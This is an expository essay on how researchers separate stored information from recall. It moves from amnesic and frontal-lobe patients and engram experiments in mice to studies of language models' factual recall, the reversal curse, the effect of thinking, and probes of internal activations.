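Many healthy people can use knowledge they had overlooked if they get a hint or extra time. Some brain injuries cause gaps that last for years, so they are a better test of whether a person can lose one of these abilities and keep another.

### Skill without recollection

Henry Molaison (1926–2008), known in research papers as H.M., had severe epilepsy. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* describes how the surgeon William Scoville operated on both of Molaison's medial temporal lobes. The operation eased his seizures but left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds.

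The psychologist Brenda Milner gave H.M. a pencil and asked him to trace the outline of a star while he watched in a mirror, with his arm hidden from direct view. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of the task and it did not even feel familiar. He still had the skill a year later. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) reports the same pattern in patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease. They recalled and recognised little of their practice, but they learned as well as healthy people, kept the skill from one day to the next and could use it on a new pattern. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, which involves keeping a stylus on a moving target, and found that all 28 people with amnesia learned normally.

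Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed in 1980 that the abilities spared in amnesia include more than hand movements. Their amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words as quickly as healthy people did, and kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire concluded that Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that corresponds to a distinction in the brain.

H.M. learned to steer a pencil while watching it in a mirror, but forgot that he had practised. These are different pieces of information, so his case differs from that of the cook who smothers a fire but cannot state the rule. Many healthy people could not put the mirror skill into words either. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. also received spoken instructions every time and was able to use them, so he had more help from facts than the usual account suggests. A cook with H.M.'s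 amnesia might become quicker at covering a fire with a lid, but someone would have to keep telling him what the lid was for.

### One patient with the facts, another with the response

Bechara and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge relative to the amygdala*, compared two kinds of learning about the same events. They used conditioning, in which a picture or sound repeatedly comes with something that provokes a bodily reaction, such as a startling noise. Healthy people usually begin to react to the picture or sound alone, for example by sweating slightly, and can also say which ones came with the noise. Three patients with damage on both sides of the brain did not learn both:

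| Site of the damage | Learned which signals were paired | Developed a bodily response |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Yes | No |
| Hippocampus | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

A single scale of memory strength cannot explain both patients' results. If a bodily response takes a stronger memory than a correct statement does, that could explain the first patient, but the second has the reverse pattern. Both tests also concern which signals came with the unpleasant event, so comparing them is fairer than comparing H.M.'s skill with his recollections, which did not concern the same information.

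A single real case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can have one ability without the other, but researchers still have to show that the case is real. If one healthy adult in ten showed no measurable response in such an experiment, there would be a 10% chance that the patient with amygdala damage would have failed even without the injury. LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues (1995) reduce this worry by studying a group of patients who had had surgery on one temporal lobe. The group acquired conditioned responses less well than healthy people, and neither sensory problems nor generally weak bodily reactions could explain the difference. However, this result supports only half of the double dissociation, and the surgery affects more than the amygdala.

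Two groups of patients also showed opposite deficits in another kind of learning. People with amnesia learned normally to predict which of two outcomes would follow a set of cues, but remembered little of the training. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but did not learn to predict the outcomes. Because these results come from groups, they are less likely to reflect the oddities of a single patient, although they again compare a skill with the memory of practising it.

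The three cases show that a person can learn to state a fact without learning to react to it, or learn to react to it without learning to state it. They do not show how often such injuries have these effects or which part of each damaged region matters, and they do not rule out Chater's objection that one system may serve both abilities up to a late step. A bodily reaction is still less than applied knowledge, since someone who sweats at a warning sound has not yet decided to do anything about it.

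### Stating an instruction without following it

Damage to the frontal lobes can cause a failure much closer to the reciter's. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call it goal neglect, disregarding part of a task despite having understood it. In their best-known task, pairs of letters and digits appear rapidly side by side, and the participant reads aloud only the letters on one side. Near the end, a plus or minus sign shows which side to read from then on. People with goal neglect carry on as if the sign had not appeared, although they can explain what it means.

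These people can recall the instruction when asked. They are also told in advance exactly when to use it, unlike the students to whom Gick and Holyoak gave no hint. Goal neglect is therefore some of the clearest evidence that people can recall information and still not use it.

It is less clear what goes wrong when the sign appears. Someone may not think of the instruction at that moment, or may think of it and fail to act. In the first case, her access table would have the instruction in the row for questions but not in the row for seeing the sign while reading letters. She could state the instruction before and after the task in either case.

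A simple lapse of attention is a rival explanation. If a participant never noticed the sign, she had no occasion to use the rule, and her failure is not evidence of how she holds it, so an experimenter would need to check that she saw the sign. Attention in a broader sense, however, is part of Duncan's own explanation. In *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* (1995), he attributes goal neglect to a weakness in selecting goals, which matters most when a task is new or the surroundings give little prompting. He and his colleagues link the ability to select goals to general intelligence as well as to the frontal lobes. On this account, the person has all the information she needs but has trouble acting on it.

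Lack of motivation explains the failure less well. A participant who did not care about the task would have little reason to keep reading out the correct letters while ignoring one instruction, although she might find the extra instruction too much effort. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes similar trouble in a more lifelike setting. Three patients with injuries involving the prefrontal area had to divide 15 to 30 minutes among several fairly simple, open-ended tasks, and typically spent too long on one. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, which is evidence against a general unwillingness to try. But in those tests the examiner tells the patient what to do next, so a patient who no longer starts things on her own could still score well.

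### Recovering a memory with light

Patients can show a gap between what they can state and what they can do, but when a patient fails every test, the information may be lost or the patient may be unable to recall it. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* explains that most animal research has the same problem, because an animal may perform poorly after failing to form, keep or recall a memory. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a way to test whether mice still stored memories that no longer showed in their behavior.

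They began by labelling cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while a mouse learned. Highly active brain cells switch on a gene called *c-Fos*. In specially bred mice carrying an added virus, this also made the cells produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that allows blue light to make a cell fire. Doxycycline, a drug in the mice's food, prevented labelling until the researchers removed it about a day before training. Engram cells are the cells that carry a memory trace, or engram.

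The mice then received foot shocks in a chamber. A mouse that remembers the shocks freezes when it returns there. Immediately after training, some mice received an injection of anisomycin, which blocks the protein production that a new memory normally needs to last, and the others received salt water. In the chamber the next day, the anisomycin mice froze much less than the others.

A day later, the researchers put both groups in a different chamber, where neither froze until blue light activated the labelled cells. Both groups then froze to the same degree. But the light restored the behaviour only while it was on, and the next day the anisomycin mice again froze little in the original chamber.

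Mice that had been in the chamber without shocks did not freeze in response to the light. Mice also did not freeze if the researchers had disrupted their memory formation during training by silencing another part of the hippocampus. This second control is more relevant to storage, because those mice had received shocks and had labelled cells but apparently had no memory that the light could recover.

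The labelled cells of the anisomycin mice lacked the strengthened connections that learning normally produces, and they had fewer dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where a cell receives signals. They were still more likely to connect with labelled cells in the next region than with unlabelled ones. Ryan and colleagues suggested that this pattern of connections stores the information, while stronger connections help ordinary cues reach it. Their proposal resembles the difference between availability and accessibility, expressed in terms of cells.

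Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer's*, applied the method to mice carrying human gene mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease. At seven months, these mice remembered the shocks an hour after training but poorly a day later. Light made them freeze as much as healthy mice did, but even repeated light sessions did not restore their memory when they returned to the chamber.

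Roy and colleagues labelled cells in the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the dentate gyrus, and used a different pattern of light, delivered in rapid pulses, to strengthen the connections between cells that had been active during learning. The dendritic spines recovered, and the mice froze in the original chamber without light stimulation. The improvement was still present six days after training. Strengthening a much broader set of connections did not help, and when the researchers destroyed the labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, the mice froze less again.

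The results do not establish that people with early Alzheimer's disease retain the memories they cannot recall. At nine months the mice already failed the one-hour test, which suggests that they were no longer forming memories properly. A scientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science, commenting on Roy and colleagues on the website Alzforum, objected that the mice were not models of early Alzheimer's disease, because patients at that stage already have abnormal tau protein and dying brain cells. Guglielmo, Di Nardo and colleagues (2025), in *Chemogenetic manipulation of learning‐tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits*, improved memory in another strain with a drug-activated receptor instead of light, but said it was unclear whether the disease disrupts how memories are formed or how they are retrieved.

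### Whether light finds a memory or creates the behaviour

Light might make a mouse freeze by directly activating cells that control fear or freezing, without reminding the mouse of anything. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, tested this in healthy mice, using a faster method that can label cells active during particular moments of training. They studied CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The mice froze in a neutral chamber when the researchers reactivated cells labelled during the shocks or during the freezing that followed, but not when they reactivated cells labelled before the first shock or while the mice were moving about afterwards.

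They then labelled cells during shocks that came as soon as the mice entered the chamber, too early for the mice to connect the chamber with the shock. Light on those cells caused no freezing, and neither did light on cells labelled in mice that froze by instinct at a threat overhead. The light's effect therefore depends on the mouse having learned something, and is not simply a replay of a reaction to pain or an instinct to freeze. Silencing the shock and freezing cells also reduced freezing in the original chamber, which suggests that ordinary recall relies on them too.

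Freezing is a crude measure, since any frightening memory could produce it. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) used a more specific measure in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*. Their mice learned to avoid one zone of a circular arena, and each developed its own way of doing so. Two weeks after labelling, the researchers shone light on the labelled cells in an arena where the mice had never received a shock. The seven mice with cells labelled during avoidance kept away from the corresponding zone, and each tended to favour the same part of the arena as it had in training. Six mice with cells labelled in the neutral arena did not. It is hard to see how light could produce such a specific preference unless the mouse had retained it.

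In recordings from mice running for food, light increased the firing of 22% of labelled cells and 19% of unlabelled ones, which is not a reliable difference. Cells that normally fired together continued to do so. Jou and colleagues conclude that the light triggers patterns already in the network rather than imposing a new one, and they urge caution about crediting the labelled cells alone. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, notes that stimulation also affects nearby cells, so the activation of engram cells cannot fully explain the improvements in memory. These findings weaken claims about where a memory is located, but they do not weaken the evidence that the mouse has the memory.

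The light may also act as further training. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) reports that sleep-deprived mice forgot another mouse they had met, but appeared to recognise it two days after researchers reactivated the labelled cells, with no light during the test. The paper suggests that the reactivation may serve as "a learning-like event". Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe a clear case of light helping to create a new memory. If researchers activate the cells for one place while a mouse has a different experience, the mouse can form a false memory that links the two.

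Further training cannot explain the 2015 experiment, because the anisomycin mice froze as soon as the light activated the cells and were still amnesic the next day. It could more plausibly explain the lasting recovery that Roy and colleagues achieved, because blocking protein production prevented that recovery, as it does ordinary learning. But their mice received the pulses in an open arena, without shocks. Nothing in the treatment could have taught them that the original chamber was dangerous, so at least part of that information must have survived.

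The label may also supply information that the mouse has lost, because it is a lasting record of which cells were active during training and the researchers rely on it to find them again. Suppose an amnesic mouse keeps the link from those cells to fear but loses the link from the chamber to the cells. Light would still make the mouse freeze, because it activates the cells in place of the chamber. The mouse would have stored part of what it learned, but not necessarily the whole fact that this chamber is dangerous. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names raised the same doubt. The lasting recovery in Roy and colleagues' mice makes it less likely that the link from the chamber was entirely gone, although those researchers also relied on the label to choose which connections to strengthen.

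### Which states each design separates

| Design | What remains | What is missing | States it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror drawing and mirror reading | An improved skill | Memory of having practised | Stored information from recall, but for different information |
| Conditioning after brain injury | The facts in one patient, the bodily response in another | The other of the two | Recall from an automatic response, in both directions |
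| Goal neglect | The ability to state an instruction | Following it at the right moment | Recall from applied knowledge, in one direction |
| Light activation in amnesic mice | Freezing or avoidance under light | The same behaviour in response to natural cues | Stored information from its ordinary use |

The mouse experiments cannot separate recall from applied knowledge, because a mouse that freezes in the chamber is both recalling and applying what it learned, and it has no other way to report what it remembers. Goal neglect separates them in only one direction, since people who show it can state an instruction but do not follow it. The opposite case would be a patient who reliably follows an instruction at the right moment but cannot state it, even with a good cue. Bechara and colleagues' patient with hippocampal damage comes closest, but that patient acquired only a bodily reaction.

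## Testing what language models store and recall by their answers

When people take two memory tests, the first can affect the second. A language model's parameters stay the same during testing, so if each question starts with an empty context window, one question cannot help the model answer the next. If the model fails a question but answers it correctly when given a better cue, either it had already stored the answer or the cue supplied it.

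Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used this method to test whether models get facts wrong because they never stored them or because they cannot recall them. They relied only on the models' answers, so they could include commercial models whose parameters and internal activity outsiders cannot examine.

### Ten tasks for each fact

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training text. Each fact links two items in the order an article mentions them. For example, an article about the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question names Love and Money and asks for the bassist, while a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band.

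| Tasks | What the model receives | What the tasks measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two source-context tasks | The article up to the point where the answer appears, either to continue or with a direct question at the end | Encoding |
| Four open questions | A direct and a reverse question, each in two wordings, without the article | Knowledge |
| Four multiple-choice questions | The same four questions with four possible answers | Recognition |

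Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI did each task eight times with thinking and eight times without, producing about 4.5 million answers. One of the thirteen, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with 98.2% of its grades in a sample. If a model gives *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers to a question *q*, its score is *g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*), which leaves out answers that are partly correct or too vague to grade. The model passes if its score is above 0.5.

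A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two source-context tasks, and as known if it passes all four open questions. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding only when the model answered without thinking first, because thinking might let it work out an answer it had not stored.

The study's "known" is close to ready recall in the kitchen example, since the answer has to survive changes of wording and direction. Its "encoded" is an inference about stored information, because the source-context tasks do not look inside the model. In these tasks the model has to produce an answer that the text does not contain, so they also test recall, with a very rich cue. Google Research's post about the study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, describes recall as retrieving facts without external cues, but any question is a cue. The study therefore compares recall with rich cues to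 recall with sparse ones.

### Five profiles

The scores place each fact in one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Suppose an article says that the fountain in the (invented) town of Brackmoor is by the sculptor Ilse Varn. A model might get these scores:

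| Task | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 of 8 | – |
| Direct question after the article's opening | 5 of 7, and one too vague to grade | – |
| Direct question, first wording | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Direct question, second wording | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reverse question, first wording | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reverse question, second wording | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

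The model encodes the fact, because 5/7 is above 0.5. Without thinking, it fails the last question, so it does not know the fact. With thinking, it passes all four, so its profile is "recall with thinking". If the last score had been 4 of 8, which is exactly 0.5 and not above it, the profile would have been "recall failure", even though the model named the sculptor every time it was asked in the first wording.

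That is a large change for two answers, but the overall results do not depend much on the pass mark. Calderon and colleagues tried five other pass marks, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts even when a score had to exceed 0.99.

### What the thirteen models stored and recalled

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models in the study. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller Google models, and the versions below have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

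| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% of all the facts although it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. These totals, added up from the profiles, match the range of 26–34% that Calderon and colleagues give in one place, but not the 25–33% they give in another. Even with thinking, the two models could not recall 11–12% of the facts. Across the seven models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall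 directly.

They also conclude that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better. However, their figures for Gemma 3 suggest that recall improved with size too. The 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models directly recalled about 6%, 24%, 37% and 47% of the facts they encoded. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the 27B model than in the 1B model, but mainly because the 27B model encodes so many more facts.

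Recall was worse for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of over 21 points.

Twelve of the thirteen models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

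### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model has to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact, but all four others to know it. This creates a gap even if the six tasks are equally hard. For example, if a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it will encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of them. These figures are similar to the real ones for the best models, even though the example assumes that the article makes no difference.

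In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the results are not independent. If the model in the example always passed either all the questions about a fact or none, it would encode and know the same 90% of facts. But the rule could easily account for a gap as large as GPT-5's. If results were independent and tasks equally hard, GPT-5 would need a 78% chance of passing each task to encode 95.3% of the facts, and it would then know only 38% of all the facts. It actually knew about 62%. The reported gap is therefore not evidence on its own that a model recalls facts less well without the article.

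Much of the gap also comes from counting reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts but all four questions for about 65%. Counting only direct questions would cut its gap by about half.

The rule cannot explain the effect of direction, because it required models to pass both direct and reverse questions in two wordings. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

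The rule also cannot make rare facts harder than popular ones, since it applies equally to both, but it can exaggerate the difference. If results on each task were independent, a 77% chance of success per task for rare facts and 93% for popular ones would reproduce Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rates, but the model would know 34% of the rare facts and 75% of the popular ones. A real difference in difficulty would then look small in the encoding rates and very large in the share of facts known. Rare facts are therefore harder for these models, but the contrast between 5 points and 21 does not establish that models store rare facts nearly as well as popular ones and only struggle to recall them.

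A fairer comparison would use the same direct question with and without the article's opening before it, and the same pass mark for both. The two tasks would then differ only in the cue, like the two kinds of booklet that Tulving and Pearlstone gave out.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether wording affected their results and found no significant difference in overall success rates across 104 comparisons. But a model could answer 90% of questions correctly in each of two wordings and miss different facts in each, so similar averages do not show that it can still recall a particular fact when the question is reworded.

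The results also fit a single scale of strength better than the profile names suggest. Fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, as one would expect if facts differed only in how strongly a model held them and open questions needed more strength than source-context tasks.

### Whether the cue supplies the answer

An article can also help a model work out a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting answers that the preceding text gave away, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. But one of their example questions asks what condition caused Erika Nordby to spend two hours without a heartbeat before she was revived. Someone who had never heard of her might well guess hypothermia.

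Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had the same articles and still encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the articles do not usually make the answers obvious. However, a larger model may guess better because it has more background information to combine with an article. Some of the facts that GPT-5 appears to have encoded could therefore be good guesses. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names raised the same difficulty.

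*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a much smaller cue. It gives the model only the first token of the answer, meaning its first word or fragment, and has the model complete it. It also tests the model with the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and were equally likely beforehand. If the model completes those just as readily, its success with the right answer is little evidence of what it stored. Even one token can narrow the possible answers considerably, though. For example, few likely names for a Scottish bassist begin with "Pater".

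### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but the name and the description always came in the same order.

| Order in the training sentences | Correct when the question kept the order | Correct when the question reversed it |
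|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a model had learned facts with the name first and then received only the description, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders made no difference. Yet models could easily reverse a fact if the sentence stating it was in the context window, so they were capable of the inference.

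Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them correctly. They then gave it each parent it had named correctly and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded at least once in ten attempts for 33% of these parents, which should be compared with 100%, not 79%, because it had already got all of these pairs right in the other direction. GPT-4 may have avoided some questions because it was trained to protect people's privacy, but the older Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

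Researchers at first looked for the cause in how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, trained to predict the next word, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on a copy with the words in reverse order but names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. Both results suggest that a model trained in the usual way does not store the link from B to A.

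Calderon and colleagues think the problem is recall instead. They found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from four answers, and were easier for nine of the thirteen models. They argue that a model with no link from Paterson to Love and Money should fail the reverse question in any format.

For those nine models, reversing the question lowered scores on open questions and raised them on multiple choice. A single scale of strength cannot produce this kind of crossing, which is what Dunn and Kirsner looked for. But the result counts as a crossing only if the wrong options were equally tempting in both directions. In the Love and Money example, one wrong option in the reverse question is Friends Again, which can be ruled out because the question names it as the musicians' former band.

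A more basic problem is that the options in a reverse question include the band's name. A model can start from "Love and Money", recall that its bassist was Paterson and confirm that this matches the question, using only the link it learned from the article. Success on multiple choice therefore shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has stored the link in both directions. The source-context tasks cannot show this either, because they test only the direct order. A reverse version would have been too easy, since the article often mentions the answer, usually in its title.

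The two studies may also have found different failures. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order in which each fact was worded when GPT-3 saw it. Calderon and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia, which other texts may have stated in the reverse order, so some of their models may have a weak reverse link where GPT-3 had none.

A model that can name a band's bassist but not a bassist's band resembles Jack, who could recall his neighbour's flat from her name but not her name from her flat. An access table can describe both cases, but it doesn't show whether the reverse link is missing or just weak. The effect of thinking before answering is better evidence that the model already has the information it needs. When GPT-5 did so, the difference between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2. Its parameters had not changed, so it cannot have acquired a new link, but it could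 have listed several bands and checked the bassist of each.

Multiple-choice scores also need care as evidence that a model still has facts it no longer recalls. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after further training in a specialist field, scores on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. But the multiple-choice tests cover different facts. TriviaQA answers also had to match exactly, so a model that began to phrase its answers differently would lose points even if it had forgotten nothing.

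### Why thinking helps a model recall a single fact

Thinking obviously helps with many-step calculations, but most WikiProfile questions need only one fact. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking would help with these. It might make answers more varied, so that one is occasionally right by luck. It might also let a model infer the answer from other facts, or help it recall the answer itself.

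The correct answers of the models trained to think became more consistent, so luck does not explain their gains. Luck may explain the gains of the Gemma models, which were prompted rather than trained to think, because they produced a correct answer to more questions but did so less reliably.

Calderon and colleagues argue against inference on the grounds that thinking recovered few of the facts that a model had not encoded. They put the share at 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another, and the profiles give roughly 4–19%, depending on the model. These percentages rest on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. Calderon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that has not stored a fact may lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

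Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the mechanism more directly. They used three models that can run with or without thinking and two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which required a single fact. They collected 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, often by more as *k* grew, so repeated attempts without thinking were a poor substitute for it.

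One experiment replaced a model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra length and not just from the switch to thinking mode. Length probably helps because each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. With real thinking, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of questions. Meaningless text thus provided most of the benefit of thinking on a single attempt, but no amount of it fully matched real thinking across many attempts.

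The content of a model's thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that one model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that repeated the question or gave its answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. These facts helped the model more than meaningless text of the same length did. They still helped, though less, when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

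For example, when the model answered without thinking, it wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When given the list of the first nine kings that it had produced while thinking, it correctly named Birendra. The people who spent hours naming old schoolmates may have done something similar, with each name cueing the next.

In these results, recall depends on how much computation a model can do before answering, as well as on the cue. An access table for a model would need separate rows for answers with and without thinking, even if the question is the same.

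Cues that a model writes for itself can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each piece of thinking. On one set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but the difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Even then, the false fact may not have caused the wrong answer, since an earlier mistake in the attempt could have led to both. They estimated that keeping only attempts with verified facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

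### Training models to reach what they have stored

If models store more than they can recall, training might improve recall without teaching them new facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models that think by default do not think as well as they could when recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four models, but three of the four did slightly worse on mathematics with the same instruction.

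They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions, rewarding it for a correct final answer regardless of what it wrote while thinking. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same trivia set and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions people had typed into Google. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. These scores include correct answers that were not in exactly the expected form. Under strict matching, the trivia score rose much further, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but part of that gain probably came from learning to answer briefly.

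This kind of reward can reinforce a correct answer only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. The gains, especially on questions from other sources, are therefore more likely to come from better recall than from new facts. But the model's thinking did not look clearly better after training, and often it stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that there may be no sharp line between better reasoning and better judgment about which guess to trust. The tiny gain on SimpleQA is also hard to interpret, because a model of this size may never have stored most of the facts it tests, and better recall could not produce those.

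## Reading stored facts from a model's internal activity

When a language model fails every question about a fact, its answers cannot show whether its parameters still store any part of that fact. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its internal activity, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one property in that activity.

### How a probe works

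A model computes in stages called layers, and at each layer it represents every word or fragment as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To build a probe for correct answers, researchers run the model on many questions, each with a proposed answer after it. They record the list of numbers at one layer and label the answer correct or incorrect. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a value between 0 and 1:

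*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* the weights and *b* the constant. If the list were only 2 and −1, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and *p* would be about 0.73. Researchers read this as a 73% probability that the answer is correct. Training changes the probe's weights and constant but not the model.

The model has to process a proposed answer before the probe can evaluate it, so this kind of probe is more like a test of recognition than of recall.

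### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models store more facts than they express. They needed a definition of knowledge that applied equally to a model's answers and to its internal activity, so they based it on ranking. A model's knowledge of a question, *K*, is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

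Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a scoring method gives "Canberra" 0.9, "Sydney" 0.7, "the city of Canberra" 0.6, "Melbourne" 0.4 and "Perth" 0.1. Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. The method scores the correct answer higher in every pair except "the city of Canberra" and "Sydney", so *K* = 5/6, or about 0.83, which is below the *K* = 1 required for full knowledge.

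Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores and one internal score. Two of the external scores came from the probability that the model would generate the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability that the model would call the answer correct when shown it. The internal score was the probe's output. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score gives a reliably higher average *K* than any external one.

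The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another model graded the answers. For 64% of questions on average, the correct answer was missing, so the researchers added it from their dataset.

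The probe gave the highest average *K* for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its score was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge an answer, so the models recognised correct answers better than they produced them.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gekhman and colleagues show how each method ranked two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones for Gemma, which makes eight pairs:

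| Source of the score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, even though it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. Both would have failed a cutoff of 0.5, but *K* measures only whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones.

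For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when the model had never generated it. Excluding questions where the model had given the correct answer in other words lowered this to 7.2%. Luck is unlikely to explain the result, at least for the marriage questions, where the figures imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question. The probe also can't simply have learned which answers the model was likely to give, because it would then have ranked an answer the model never gave near the bottom.

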